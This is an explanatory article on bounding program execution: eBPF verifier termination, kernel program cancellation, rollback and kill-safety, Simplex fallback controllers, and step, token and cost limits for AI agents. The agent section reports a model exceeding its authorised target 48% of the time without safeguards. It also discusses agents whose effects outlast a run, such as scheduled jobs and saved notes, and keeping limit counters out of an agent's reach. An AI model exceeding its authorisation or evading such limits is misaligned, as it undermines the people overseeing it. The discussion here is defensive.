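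The verifier gives up after simulating about one million instructions in total across all paths. This limit keeps the check from taking too long, but it doesn't restrict how many instructions the program may execute later.

As a result, the verifier can reject programs that would stop quickly. If a loop has 10 instructions and makes 200,000 passes, simulating every pass takes two million instructions, although the real loop would finish in a few milliseconds. A program that makes 20 separate yes-or-no tests has 2²⁰ possible paths, or just over a million. If each test leaves a difference that matters later, the verifier has to simulate every path, although a real run follows only one.

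Other programs stop for reasons the verifier can't detect. Suppose a program takes a 32-bit number from a network packet and applies the Collatz rule until it reaches 1. Computers have checked all these numbers, and none needs much more than a thousand steps. But the verifier has only a range for the number, which doesn't show that the loop will end. A programmer can usually get the verifier to accept such a loop by adding a step limit, in the form of a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of passes.

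### A two-minute program that passes

eBPF programs can call *helpers*, which are kernel functions that do things on their behalf, much like host calls in WebAssembly. One helper, bpf_loop, runs a given function a given number of times. The verifier has to check the function but doesn't have to simulate every pass, since the helper can't go on forever.

Sahu and Williams showed how slow such a program can be in *When BPF programs need to die*, a talk at a Linux developers' conference in November 2023. In their example, an outer loop makes 1,000 passes, and each pass runs an inner loop that prints "Hello World" 100,000 times. The program is a few lines long and certain to stop, but it prints 100 million messages and takes about two minutes.

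That works out at about 1.2 microseconds per message. The kernel allows bpf_loop up to 8,388,608 passes, so two nested loops of that size would print about 70 trillion messages, which would take more than two and a half years at the same speed.

One could try to estimate a program's running time before accepting it. *Re-thinking termination guarantee of eBPF* (2024), a Virginia Tech thesis, combined code analysis with measurements to produce a range of possible times. The range included the actual time but was too broad to be very useful by itself. Running time also depends on things outside the program, such as how long it waits for a lock that other code holds.

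### Ranking functions

The verifier's main method is to follow the program's paths to the end. A more general method is to find a *ranking function*, a whole number computed from the program's current state that falls on every pass through a loop but never goes below zero, like the counter in the wrapper W.

Take this loop, in which x and y are whole numbers:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    toss a coin
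    if heads, lower x by 1
    if tails, lower y by 1
```

We can't predict which number will reach zero first, but x + y falls by one on every pass, so it is a ranking function. If x starts at 3 and y at 4, the loop makes at most six passes, because by then the sum has fallen from 7 to 1 and one of the numbers must be zero. The proof shows that the loop ends and also gives us a limit on the number of passes.

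If we change the third line so that heads lowers x by 1 and also sets y to a number the user types in, the sum can go up. But the loop still ends, because x can fall only three times, and y goes down steadily between those falls. To prove this, we compare pairs (x, y) by x first, and by y only if the x values are equal. The pair gets smaller on every pass, and pairs of non-negative whole numbers can't keep getting smaller forever.

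This second proof gives no upper bound on the running time. After one toss of heads, the user might type 5 or a trillion, so nobody can calculate a maximum number of passes from the starting values of 3 and 4.

It is also easy to prove that the loop that makes 200,000 passes terminates, because the number of passes left is a ranking function. The verifier has begun to use related methods. The list of changes for *Linux 7.4-rc2* (Torvalds, 2026), a test version released in November, mentions *scalar evolution*, a compiler technique that works out how a variable changes from pass to pass without simulating each one. This could let the verifier accept longer loops, but it would help little with the Collatz loop, for which nobody knows a general ranking function.

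### Automatic provers and total languages

Some programs search for ranking functions automatically. Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko built a well-known one, Terminator, at Microsoft Research in 2006 and used it on Windows device drivers, which run inside the kernel much as eBPF programs do.

Terminator builds up a set of ranking functions instead of looking for a single one that covers every path. It checks whether the program can go round a loop without lowering any function in the set. If so, it looks for a new function that falls on that path, adds it and checks again. The proof is complete when, for any two times the program reaches the top of the loop, at least one function is lower at the later time. Comparing only consecutive passes isn't enough, because one function could fall while another rises, and then the reverse, forever.

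If Terminator can't find a suitable function, the program may have an endless loop, or the search may have missed the right function. The search can also go on indefinitely, so people run termination provers under a time limit.

Another option is to write the program in a language in which every program stops, such as the one Rocq uses to define functions. These languages exclude some useful programs that would stop, and they don't ensure that a program is fast. Ackermann's function takes only a few lines to define in Rocq, but its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits, and computing it directly from the definition takes more steps than any computer could perform.

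### Limiting the time in a loop

For programs that might take too long, Linux needs a mechanism that acts while they run. Version 6.15 added a partial solution, a timed version of an instruction called may_goto. A programmer puts this instruction in a loop, and the verifier accepts the loop because the instruction will eventually force the program out of it.

The older version allowed the loop 8,388,608 passes, while the new one allows it 250 milliseconds. Reading the clock on every pass would be slow, so the new version uses a counter that starts at 65,535 and goes down by one per pass, according to the Linux kernel's description of the change. When the counter reaches zero, the kernel reads the clock and either refills the counter or ends the loop. In a test with an empty loop, each pass took 0.42 nanoseconds, compared with 0.36 for the version without a clock.

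When the time is up, the program leaves the loop and continues from the next instruction. It still holds its locks and memory and releases them in the usual way, so the kernel doesn't have to clean up.

A slow loop can run for much longer than its 250-millisecond allowance. Suppose each pass takes 10 microseconds. The kernel first reads the clock after 65,535 passes, or about 0.66 seconds, and only then starts the allowance. It reads the clock again 0.66 seconds later and ends the loop, which has by then run for about 1.3 seconds. The counter also resets each time the program calls the function that contains the loop. The developers therefore treated a limit on the whole program as a separate problem, to solve once Linux could cancel programs.

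### Releasing what the program holds

To cancel a program, the kernel needs a record of the locks and other resources the program holds at that moment. Jia and colleagues describe *KFlex*, a research system based on eBPF that inserts a *cancellation point* wherever the program jumps backwards. The verifier records in advance what the program will hold at each point, so the kernel can stop the program there and release those resources. It can't stop the program between these points, so a slow helper call delays the stop.

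Juntong Deng's approach, posted in February 2025, tracks resources while the program runs. In *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs*, Alden (2025) explains that the verifier first finds the largest number of resources the program can hold at once, and the kernel reserves a table of that size. Whenever the program acquires a resource, the kernel records it and its type in the table, then removes the entry when the program releases it. To cancel the program, the kernel would go through the table and call the right release function for each entry.

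This would in principle let the kernel release everything at any time, but it makes every acquisition and release a little slower. Deng's proof of concept did the tracking but did not yet stop programs. It covered 39 pairs of newer kernel functions, and the older helpers would have needed separate work. Deng hoped that the verifier would eventually make the tracking unnecessary.

Jia and colleagues' *Rex* does not use the verifier. Programmers write in a restricted form of Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors, and a timer stops any program that runs too long. Rex records each resource in a buffer as the program acquires it. When a program runs out of time, the timer diverts it to a routine that releases everything in the buffer and returns an error to the kernel.

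If the timer goes off while the program is inside a helper, Rex waits for the helper to return, because interrupting it could leave the kernel's records in disorder. Rex also waits if something else has interrupted the program at that moment. A program stuck waiting for a lock inside a helper would never return, so Rex lets a program hold only one lock at a time. Rex can't stop programs that run inside certain hardware interrupts.

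Under Rex, a program can run for almost twice the time limit. Rex checks programs at fixed intervals, and both the interval and the limit equal the time after which Linux reports a stalled processor, 21 seconds by default. A program that starts just after one check will be slightly under the limit at the next, so it can run for almost 42 seconds.

### Making the program finish quickly

Sahu and Williams proposed that Linux stop a program by making it reach its normal exit early. Suppose a program reserves one object, runs a long loop, reserves a second object and then releases both. To stop the program during the loop, Linux would alter the running code so that the loop ends after the current pass and any later request for an object fails. The verifier has already required the program to handle a failed request, so the program releases the first object and exits.

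This method, *fast-path termination*, needs no list of resources, because Linux keeps the calls that release them. It adds no overhead to a program that Linux doesn't have to stop. Alexei Starovoitov, one of eBPF's maintainers, described much the same idea in a message that Dwivedi (2025) quotes and called it the cleanest solution so far.

Locks are a problem because eBPF's function for taking one can't report failure. If Linux skipped the call, the program would then change shared data without holding the lock. Sahu and Williams suggested changing the function so that programmers have to check whether it succeeded.

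In 2025 Raj Sahu and Siddharth Chintamaneni posted code for the fast path. Their first version, in April, moved a running program into an altered copy of itself. The September version alters the program in place, so it affects every run in progress. The patch uses Linux's existing detector for stuck processors and acts after three quarters of the time Linux would wait before printing a warning. With the default settings, this is about 15 seconds, so the "Hello World" program would end long before its two minutes were up.

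The program doesn't stop immediately, because it still has to execute its remaining ordinary instructions. If the slow code belongs to the kernel, the program can't stop until that code finishes. For example, one helper searches for a region of memory and calls the eBPF program's function only once, at the end, so altering the program can't shorten the search. The patch also needs a free processor to make the changes, and it doesn't stop both programs together if one eBPF program has started inside another.

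Other developers raised two further problems. One, replying to the April posting, pointed out that eBPF programs can hand over to one another in a chain. If 32 chained programs each ran until the detector caught them, a 15-second limit would become eight minutes. Another pointed out that a program being made to finish quickly still writes to memory it shares with other software. If it calculates a total using a call that Linux has disabled, it will save the wrong total. This wouldn't harm the kernel, but it could harm an application that relies on the total.

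### What Linux had merged by late 2026

In early December 2026, Starovoitov merged a set of changes called "cancellations" into *bpf-next*, the branch where developers prepare eBPF features for future versions of Linux. Version 7.4 was already in testing, so no released kernel had the feature yet.

Judging by their titles, the changes seem to use a different method from the fast path. The titles mention *landing pads*, which are clean-up code prepared in advance for the places where a program might stop. One change cancels a program when the time allowed by its may_goto instruction runs out. Previously, the program would only have left the loop. Another change makes the verifier report which functions Linux can't cancel, so some stops will presumably still have to wait.

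Sahu and Williams had argued against landing pads in 2023 because Linux translates eBPF programs into machine code and optimises them, and a landing pad that no longer matched the final code could release the wrong resources. The new changes seem to address part of this problem, since one has the verifier look for places where a program holds resources that its landing pad doesn't release.

The kernel also has to do something sensible after it cancels a program. Several of the changes let each part of the kernel choose what a cancelled program returns. For a program that controls the speed of network connections, the networking code must be able to use that value. If the program was deciding which tasks to run, Linux treats the cancellation as a scheduler error. Linux already tries to remove any such scheduler that appears to have locked up a processor.

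### Comparing the two approaches

A check before the run rejects more programs than a cutoff does. Jia and colleagues examined 72 changes that programmers had made to three eBPF projects to satisfy the verifier, and found that the original program was safe in every case. In 27 of the changes, the programmers had split up or simplified a program because it exceeded the verifier's limits. Rex accepts programs of any size and complexity, though they must be written in its restricted form of Rust. A cutoff can also stop good programs, and it may first do so under heavy use, whereas the programmer learns about a rejection before the program is in use.

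A proof adds no checks to the running program, but satisfying the verifier can make a program slower. Jia and colleagues used Rex to rewrite BMC, a program that speeds up the data store Memcached by answering requests inside the kernel. To satisfy the verifier, BMC's original developers had split it into seven eBPF programs, which passed information through shared memory. Two programs would otherwise have been enough. On eight processor cores, the Rex version handled 1.98 million requests a second, compared with 1.92 million for the original. Stopping a program safely does add overhead, mainly when programs acquire resources. Acquiring and releasing a lock took 183 nanoseconds in Rex and 130 in eBPF, while an empty program took about 42 in both.

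Anyone who relies on a proof has to trust the program that checked it. The verifier is large and has a long record of bugs, and at the end of November 2026 its developers were still fixing leaks of kernel resources in programs it had accepted. Torvalds reported that month that, according to Starovoitov, eBPF fixes were arriving faster than new bug reports. A timer is much simpler, but the code that cleans up afterwards also has to be correct, and something must still prevent the program from overwriting the kernel's memory. Rex relies on the Rust compiler to prevent this, and the compiler is larger than the verifier. Rex users also have to trust the roughly 3,500 lines of Rust and 2,200 lines of C that Rex adds.

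One way to reduce this trust is to have the program's author supply a proof that the kernel only has to check. Jia and colleagues mention BCF, a recent proposal that requires such a proof when the verifier can't establish something by itself. Checking a ranking function is usually much easier than finding one, so the author could run a slow prover like Terminator and the kernel would not have to trust it.

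Cutting a program off generally gives a better time bound. A proof of termination may give no bound, as with the loop that reads a number from the user, or a bound of two and a half years. Engineers can calculate useful bounds in advance for code whose loops have known limits and whose instructions have known maximum times, as researchers have tried to do for seL4, but few eBPF programs come with that information. A timer works without it, but the kernel only starts trying to stop a program after 250 milliseconds in Linux or 21 seconds in Rex, so the program may run for some time longer.

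For code inside the kernel, it makes sense to enforce the time limit during the run and to prove beforehand that the program can be stopped cleanly. KFlex gets its list of resources from the verifier, and the fast path works only because the verifier has checked that every route to the exit releases what the program holds. Without the verifier's work, Linux would need to track resources as Deng and Rex do, or risk stopping a program that still held a lock.

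## What is left behind when a program is cut off, and is stopping always safe?

A program that moves £100 from account A to account B subtracts 100 from A and then adds 100 to B. If both accounts start with £500, they should end with £400 and £600. If the subtraction happens at step 40 and the addition at step 60, a step limit below 40 stops the program before it changes either account, and a limit of 60 or more lets it make both changes. With any limit from 40 to 59, the wrapper returns TIMEOUT with £400 in A and £500 in B, so £100 is missing. If the program added to B first, stopping it between the two changes would leave an extra £100 instead.

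The program is correct whenever it finishes, so someone who tested it without a step limit would find nothing wrong. Stopping a program can never break a safety property, but "every debit is followed by a matching credit" is not a safety property, because a run that has made only the debit can still make the credit until the wrapper stops it.

### Holding back, grouping, undoing and cleaning up

The simplest remedy is to let the program work on copies of the accounts. The host replaces the originals with the copies if the program finishes, and throws the copies away if it times out. While the program runs, the host has to keep other programs away from the originals, or check at the end that they haven't changed. It also has to replace both accounts at once, since the power could fail between two separate replacements. It can do this by writing a complete new set of records and then changing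 a single pointer that marks which set is current.

Holding everything back until the end is impractical for long jobs. Suppose a payroll program pays 1,000 people. Its author can make each payment a *transaction*, a group of actions that takes effect either completely or not at all. If the limit stops the program after 412 payments, 588 people are still unpaid, but no payment is half made. Each transaction should also record that it has paid that person, so the next run can skip the first 412.

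A host can make a transaction all-or-nothing by keeping a log:

1. Write "A held 500" in the log.
2. Set A to 400.
3. Write "B held 500" in the log.
4. Set B to 600.
5. Mark the transaction as complete.

If the run ends before line 5, the host reads the log backwards and restores the old balances. The log records balances rather than instructions such as "add 100 to A" because a power cut might interrupt the restoration and force the host to start again. Adding 100 a second time would make the balance wrong, whereas setting A to 500 again would change nothing. Other programs must not access either account until the transaction is over, because restoring A's old balance would erase, for example, a £50 payment made into A after line 2.

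A trusted part of the system can also clean up after the program. Operating systems keep a list of the files each program has open and the memory it uses, and release them however the program ends. Linux needs similar lists to cancel programs inside its kernel. But the list doesn't record whether the program had finished writing a file, so the operating system may close a file that is half written.

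Undoing an untrusted program's changes and cleaning up after it also take steps. If these counted towards the program's limit, the program could reach the limit and leave no steps for this work.

### Ethereum reverses the changes but charges for the work

When a transaction runs out of gas, Ethereum reverses the transaction's changes but still charges the sender. The reversal can be complete because Ethereum programs affect only Ethereum's own records, and can't send an email or start a motor. The sender has to pay because the network's computers have already done the work. If failed transactions were free, an attacker could keep the network busy by sending transactions that always run out of gas.

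One Ethereum program can call another and pass on only part of its gas. If the second program runs out, Ethereum reverses only that program's changes, and the first program receives a failure signal and continues running.

This caused trouble in 2016 for a game called King of the Ether Throne, in which players paid to become king and the game sent compensation to the previous king. Some players used wallets that were programs, and the game didn't send enough gas for these wallets to accept the payment. When a payment failed, the money went back to the game, but the game didn't check for failure and crowned the new king anyway. The failed call's effects were fully undone, but the game had still completed only one of two actions that belonged together.

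### Why Java removed Thread.stop

A Java program can run several threads that share data. Before changing that data, a thread takes a lock, as eBPF programs do, and releases it when it has finished. Early versions of Java had a method called Thread.stop, which let one thread kill another at almost any point.

Thread.stop released every lock the killed thread held. As OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024) explains, other threads could then see data the killed thread had only half changed. If a thread died between our debit and credit, for example, the next thread to read the accounts would get £400 and £500 and use those balances as if they were right. The user got no warning that the thread had been killed, and the damage might not show for hours or days. Keeping the locks would have left other threads waiting forever, as in the Linux kernel.

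Thread.stop worked by throwing an error in the target thread, so in theory a programmer could catch the error and repair the data. OpenJDK gives two reasons why this is nearly impossible. The error could occur almost anywhere, so the programmer would have to study every locked section in detail. A second stop could also arrive during the repair, so the program would have to keep retrying until the repair succeeded.

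Java removed its `Thread.stop` method in version 26. OpenJDK's *Release Note* on the removal dates the first official advice against the method to 1998. The recommended replacement is a variable that the thread checks regularly. When another thread changes the variable, the first thread finishes what it is doing and returns.

Setting a variable to tell a thread to stop leaves the data in order, but only if the thread checks the variable and stops, which an untrusted program may never do. A separate call can interrupt a thread that is waiting for input, though OpenJDK acknowledges that no technique works for every unresponsive thread.

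### Shared data that survives a killed thread

*Kill-Safe Synchronization Abstractions* (Flatt and Findler, 2004) presents a way to kill threads without damaging the data they share. Flatt and Findler call a shared object *kill-safe* if each operation on it appears to happen completely or not at all, even when someone kills a thread using it. In their example, a web server runs small programs for many users. Two of these programs share a document, and the administrator may kill either at any time.

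One method gives the shared object its own manager thread. Only the manager touches the data, and other threads send it requests. Once the manager accepts a request, it completes the operation even if the requesting thread dies. If the thread dies before then, the operation never starts.

But if thread 1 created the manager, the administrator also stops the manager when shutting down thread 1 and everything it started, and thread 2 can no longer reach the data. Flatt and Findler's system, MzScheme, therefore suspends threads instead of destroying them, so a resumed manager continues from where it stopped, with its data intact. Before each operation, thread 2 resumes the manager and links it to itself, so that the manager can run as long as thread 2 can. Without this link, the manager would stop again if the administrator suspended thread 1's group before thread 2 had sent its request.

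If the administrator shuts down both threads, neither can wake the manager, so two hostile programs can't use a shared object to keep running after the administrator has stopped them.

Flatt and Findler had earlier considered letting a thread finish a short section of code before it died. They would have needed to limit the length of that section, or a thread could have stayed in it forever. They tried counting clock ticks and program operations, but both measures were too sensitive to small changes in the program. Undoing unfinished work looked promising, but they chose the manager thread because it already provided the kind of transaction they needed.

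Kill-safety protects only single operations. If an accounts object offers just "subtract" and "add", a thread killed between the two can leave a debit without a credit. To prevent this, the object's designer has to offer "transfer" as one operation.

### Effects that nobody can undo

The host cannot use a log to undo a message somebody has read, a dose a medical pump has delivered or a movement a motor has made. The host can hold such an action back until the program finishes, or the programmer can put it after everything else that might fail. A refund or a correction may make up for a mistake, but it is a new action and may come too late.

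Sometimes the host doesn't know whether an action took place. Suppose it stops a program that has asked another bank to make a payment but hasn't yet received a reply. The bank might pay twice if the host sends the request again, but the payment might never be made if it doesn't. The usual solution is to give each payment a unique number so that the bank can ignore a repeated request.

Restricting what the program can change also helps. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha describes a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify. The host lets it rearrange a list but not add, remove or alter any items, and sets a timer. If the program finishes in time and a quick check shows that the list is in order, the host uses the result. Otherwise, the host sorts the list with a slower program that has been proved correct. The slower program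 can start from whatever order the fast one left, because any arrangement of the same items is a valid input. The result is always correct, and the total time is at most the time limit plus the time for the check and the slow sort.

### Machines that are dangerous when nobody controls them

The slow sort can start late because the list doesn't change in the meantime. But a moving car keeps moving after its control program is stopped, so stopping the program may itself cause an accident.

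Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it goes into a safe condition when it fails. Train brakes, for example, come on when the air pressure in the brake pipe drops. A *fail-operational* system, such as an aircraft's flight controls or a patient's ventilator, has to keep working even when part of it fails. For some machines, whether stopping is safe depends on the situation. A delivery robot can usually stop safely on a pavement, but not on a railway crossing.

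Stopping the program may not stop the machine it controls. Depending on the hardware, a motor that no longer receives commands may switch off or keep running at the last speed it was given.

Many machines have a *watchdog timer*, a hardware counter that counts down continuously. The control program has to reset it regularly, say every 50 milliseconds. If the program hangs, the counter reaches zero, and the watchdog restarts the computer or puts the machine into a safe condition. Unlike a step limit, which caps the whole run, a watchdog caps only the time between resets, so it suits control programs that are meant to run forever.

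A watchdog won't detect a program that sends dangerous commands but still resets the watchdog on time. Restarting also takes time. If the watchdog waits 100 milliseconds before triggering a restart, and the restart takes two seconds, a car travelling at 15 metres a second covers 31.5 metres with nothing controlling it.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha proposed a better arrangement for such machines, the *Simplex architecture*, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), a thesis that Sha supervised, describes it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. An advanced controller, which may be too complex to verify, normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to a simple, trusted *fallback controller* when necessary. Engineers now often call this kind of protection *run-time assurance*.

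Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight control software is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within conditions the secondary controller can handle.

The decision module has to act before the machine reaches a dangerous state. As Foo points out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the 2001 paper, trying to stop a car just before it hits a wall is too late to prevent the collision.

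Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, state the switching rule precisely. Let S be the set of safe states. A state is *recoverable* if the fallback controller could take over there and keep the machine in S forever, and R is the set of recoverable states. Every Δt seconds, the decision module reads the machine's state x and the advanced controller's command u. It lets the advanced controller continue only if

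- Reach≤Δt(x, u) ⊆ S, meaning that every state the machine could pass through in the next Δt seconds is safe; and
- Reach=Δt(x, u) ⊆ R, meaning that every state it could be in after Δt seconds is recoverable.

The proof that this works is by induction. The machine starts in a recoverable state. If both conditions hold, it stays safe until the next check and is recoverable at that check. If either fails, the machine is still recoverable, so the fallback controller can take over and keep it safe. The decision module never has to evaluate whether a command is good.

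Finding R is the hard part. Yang and colleagues use a *barrier certificate*, a function of the machine's state that is positive in every unsafe state and starts at zero or below. If this function can't rise above zero while the fallback controller is in charge, the machine can never become unsafe. A ranking function proves in a similar way that a program stops.

These methods usually identify only some of the recoverable states. In an example with a car approaching a stop sign at position 11.3, Yang and colleagues had to calculate as if the sign were at 10. A decision module that uses the result may therefore switch earlier than necessary.

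### How long can the controller take?

Yang and colleagues' proof treats the switch as immediate. In practice, the advanced controller may use its whole time limit L before the host gives up on it, and the switch then takes a further time δ. If τ(x) is the time left before the machine can no longer recover from state x, we need

L + δ < τ(x).

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second towards an obstacle 60 metres away, and its fallback controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The braking distance is 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres, so the car can travel another 20 metres before it has to brake. At a constant speed this takes one second, so τ = 1.

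With a time limit of 0.5 seconds and a switching delay of 0.2 seconds, the car travels 14 metres before it starts to brake, and it stops 6 metres short of the obstacle. With a time limit of 0.9 seconds, it travels 22 metres before braking and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres a second.

The calculation must use the worst command that could still be in force. If the advanced controller hung just after commanding the car to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car would travel farther before the switch and then need more room to brake. In that case τ is about 0.69 seconds, so even the 0.5-second limit is slightly too long.

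As before, a step limit can enforce L only if the host knows the longest time a step can take.

### A delivery robot with a learned controller

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex system on a wheeled robot designed for tasks such as parcel delivery. The robot has to stay within one metre of its planned path, and its controller issues a command every 50 milliseconds. The researchers used two versions of a simple path-following method as fallback controllers and spent about 100 minutes of computation per version calculating in advance where each could recover.

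In the first tests, the main controller's steering was deliberately reversed. The decision module predicted where each command would take the robot, and it switched to a fallback controller if no fallback could recover from the predicted position. In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety calculation, looking one command ahead kept the robot within a metre of the path in all 4,000 runs.

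On the real robot, it was not enough. These are the combined results for all the fallback settings and circular paths they tried:

| Look-ahead | Times the fallback took over | Times the robot strayed over 1 m | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

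The safety calculation left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. The researchers found a long enough look-ahead by experiment, so the proof doesn't cover the real robot.

Jäger and colleagues then gave the robot a neural network that had learned to drive by copying a human operator, and set the look-ahead to 0.6 seconds. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. The fallback controllers took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, not counting brief switches at the start and end of the track. In the earlier tests on circular paths, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average. The slowest of 81,749 decisions took 4.13 milliseconds, but they have not proved that a decision can never take longer.

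### When the fallback may not help

A fallback controller has also taken over from a learned one in space. In the APIARY experiment, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to fly a small robot inside the International Space Station in May 2025. During a docking attempt, the robot's software detected that its position error was too large and switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

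Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot had misjudged its position. The standard controller relies on the same position estimate, so a worse error might have caused both controllers to act wrongly. The two controllers should also differ in design, because a software fault affects every identical copy, as *GURU* (2026) notes about nuclear plants. A physical fault can cause trouble even if both programs are correct. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that damage can change how a machine responds, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. The untrusted controller also must not be able to overwrite the fallback controller or use up the processor time that the fallback needs.

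Handing control back can also cause failures. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) reports tests in which a supervisor sometimes took over from a learned drone controller to avoid collisions. With an ordinary controller, about 47% of missions that would otherwise have succeeded failed after these interruptions. Versions designed to cope with interruptions reduced this to 24–38%.

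## What do step and time limits achieve for AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions that the model's replies request. In outline:

```
Agent(task):
    start a conversation that contains the task
    repeat:
        send the conversation to the model and add its reply
        if the reply requests no tools, return it
        run the requested tools and add their results
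```

A *tool* is anything the surrounding software can do for the model, such as run a command, search the web or send an email. Tool calls are therefore much like host calls.

The model writes each reply in *tokens*, pieces of text that are often a little shorter than a word. The software caps the number of tokens in a reply, so each call is certain to end. But the loop needs a limit too, as Melo and colleagues pointed out. Otherwise, an agent trying to repair a program could edit it, run the tests, see them fail and edit it again forever.

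### What to count

The software can count tokens, tool calls, time, money or *turns*, where a turn is one call to the model. These measures can give very different results for the same run.

Suppose a task takes up 2,000 tokens. On each turn, the model writes 500 tokens and the tools return another 1,500. The model rereads the whole conversation every time, so it reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 2,000n on turn n. After n turns, it has read and written a total of

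1,000 × n(n + 1) + 500n tokens.

A limit of 500,000 tokens runs out on turn 22. If the limit covered only the tokens the model writes, the agent would get 1,000 turns, provided the model could read such a long conversation.

### The limits in Inspect

Inspect is a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for testing AI models. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes six limits on a run, with an example of each:

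| Limit | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time on the clock | 15 minutes |
| Working time | Time on the clock, minus waiting | 10 minutes |
| Messages | All messages in the conversation, including tool results | 30 |
| Tokens | Tokens read and written, or only those written | 500,000 |
| Turns | Calls to the model | 300 |
| Cost | Tokens multiplied by their prices | $2.00 |

When a run reaches a limit, Inspect ends it and scores whatever the agent has produced, nearly always as incorrect.

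One turn can include several tool calls, so a turn limit doesn't cap the number of tool calls. A message limit does, because each tool result counts as a message. If a conversation starts with two messages and every turn includes one tool call, a limit of 30 messages allows 14 turns. With four tool calls per turn, the agent goes over the limit on turn 6. Neither limit caps the work inside a tool call, and one command can run for hours, so Inspect's example gives each command a three-minute timeout.

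The token limit can also count tokens read and tokens written differently. If each token read counts a tenth as much as a token written, the agent in our example reaches 500,000 on turn 68. Inspect checks the total when the agent calls the model, so a run can go somewhat over its limit.

A cost limit works like gas and likewise depends on correct prices. In UK AISI's sample price list, a million output tokens cost $0.50 from one model and $10 from another. A $2 limit would therefore allow four million output tokens from the first model and 200,000 from the second, ignoring the cost of input. Providers sometimes answer with a different model from the one requested. If Inspect has no price for that model, it uses the requested model's price and gives a warning, so the real bill could be higher than the limit.

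Working time excludes delays the agent didn't cause, such as waiting for a busy model or for a person to approve an action. But Inspect can also miss some of the agent's work, because it doesn't count background processes in the *sandbox*, the closed-off environment where the agent's commands run, while the run is waiting. UK AISI warns that a run can last much longer than its working limit, and advises users always to set a time limit too.

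If another model monitors the agent or approves its tool calls, Inspect also deliberately doesn't count that model's tokens towards the agent's token or cost limits. Otherwise an agent that had used most of its budget might leave too little for the monitor. Because those tokens are excluded, the total cost of a run can exceed its cost limit.

### Limits in agent products

Products for building agents offer similar limits. *Agent Limits Configuration*, a docs.rs page for a tool called Nika, gives an example with limits of 20 turns, 50,000 tokens, $2 and 300 seconds. The run ends at whichever limit it reaches first, and Nika can then return the unfinished work and save the agent's progress. Our example agent would run out of tokens on turn 7, so the 20-turn limit would have no effect.

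Some products let one agent pass a job to another. Inkeep's *Configure Runtime Limits* lists a cap on the model calls a sub-agent can make each time it is active, and another on the number of transfers between sub-agents. Both are needed to limit the total number of calls. If each sub-agent could make 50 calls per turn but transfers had no cap, two sub-agents could pass a job back and forth forever. With a cap of 10 transfers, there would be at most 11 turns and so at most 550 calls.

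A spending limit may cover a period of time instead of a single run. In LangSmith, a service for testing and monitoring AI applications, an administrator can set a weekly cap on the cost of models that grade other models' work. According to LangChain, which makes LangSmith, the count resets at 00:00 UTC every Monday. A grader with a $100 cap could therefore spend $100 on Sunday evening and another $100 on Monday morning. The cap works only for models that LangSmith has prices for.

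### Keeping the counter out of reach

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time on difficult or impossible tasks when it ran without production safeguards, whereas GPT-6 Astra never did. The test was not about time limits, but it suggests that putting a limit in an agent's instructions doesn't ensure that the agent will respect it. As with any untrusted program, the counter must be where the agent can't change it.

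In Inspect, the code that calls the model also counts the turns, and it runs outside the sandbox. UK AISI calls this checking "cooperative" because the limit works only if that code reports each call to the counter. Code in Inspect's own process can suspend the working limit, but an agent's code in the sandbox can't.

### What a finished run leaves behind

Step and time limits cap the length and cost of one run, apart from small overruns and anything the limits don't count. They do much less to control what the agent does during the run. An agent with a limit of 300 turns can email a confidential file to the wrong person on turn 2. Preventing this requires a monitor that checks the email before the software sends it.

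Some effects also continue after the run ends. Suppose a user asks an agent for a daily sales report, and the agent sets up a scheduled job that calls a model every morning for 50 cents. The agent might finish within a minute and spend far less than its $2 limit, but the job will cost about $180 a year. Stopping the agent's loop doesn't cancel the job or stop a program that the agent has started on another computer.

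Messages can have the same effect, because someone may act on them later. The recipient may be another agent, which then does further work under its own limit.

Files let an agent continue a job across runs. If it saves notes at the end of each run and reads them at the start of the next, ten runs of 20 turns may finish a job that needs nearly 200. This is often what the user wants, and it is why Nika can save an agent's progress. But someone who set a 20-turn limit to keep the agent from doing anything complicated would also have to limit the number of runs or delete the notes.

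A disposable container without network access, like the Go Playground's, works here too. If the agent needs the network, the host can give it passwords that expire at the end of the run, so anything it leaves running soon loses access. Reversing the agent's changes helps only where the host controls the records. A spending cap on the whole account, rather than on each run, would also apply to the scheduled job.

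### A century of work in 88 hours

A time limit does little to restrict total work when many agents run at once. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the solution had on the order of 10,000 agents running at the same time, and it reached the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started.

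If all 10,000 had run for the whole period, they would have worked for

10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours,

which is about 100 years for a single agent. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems along the way.

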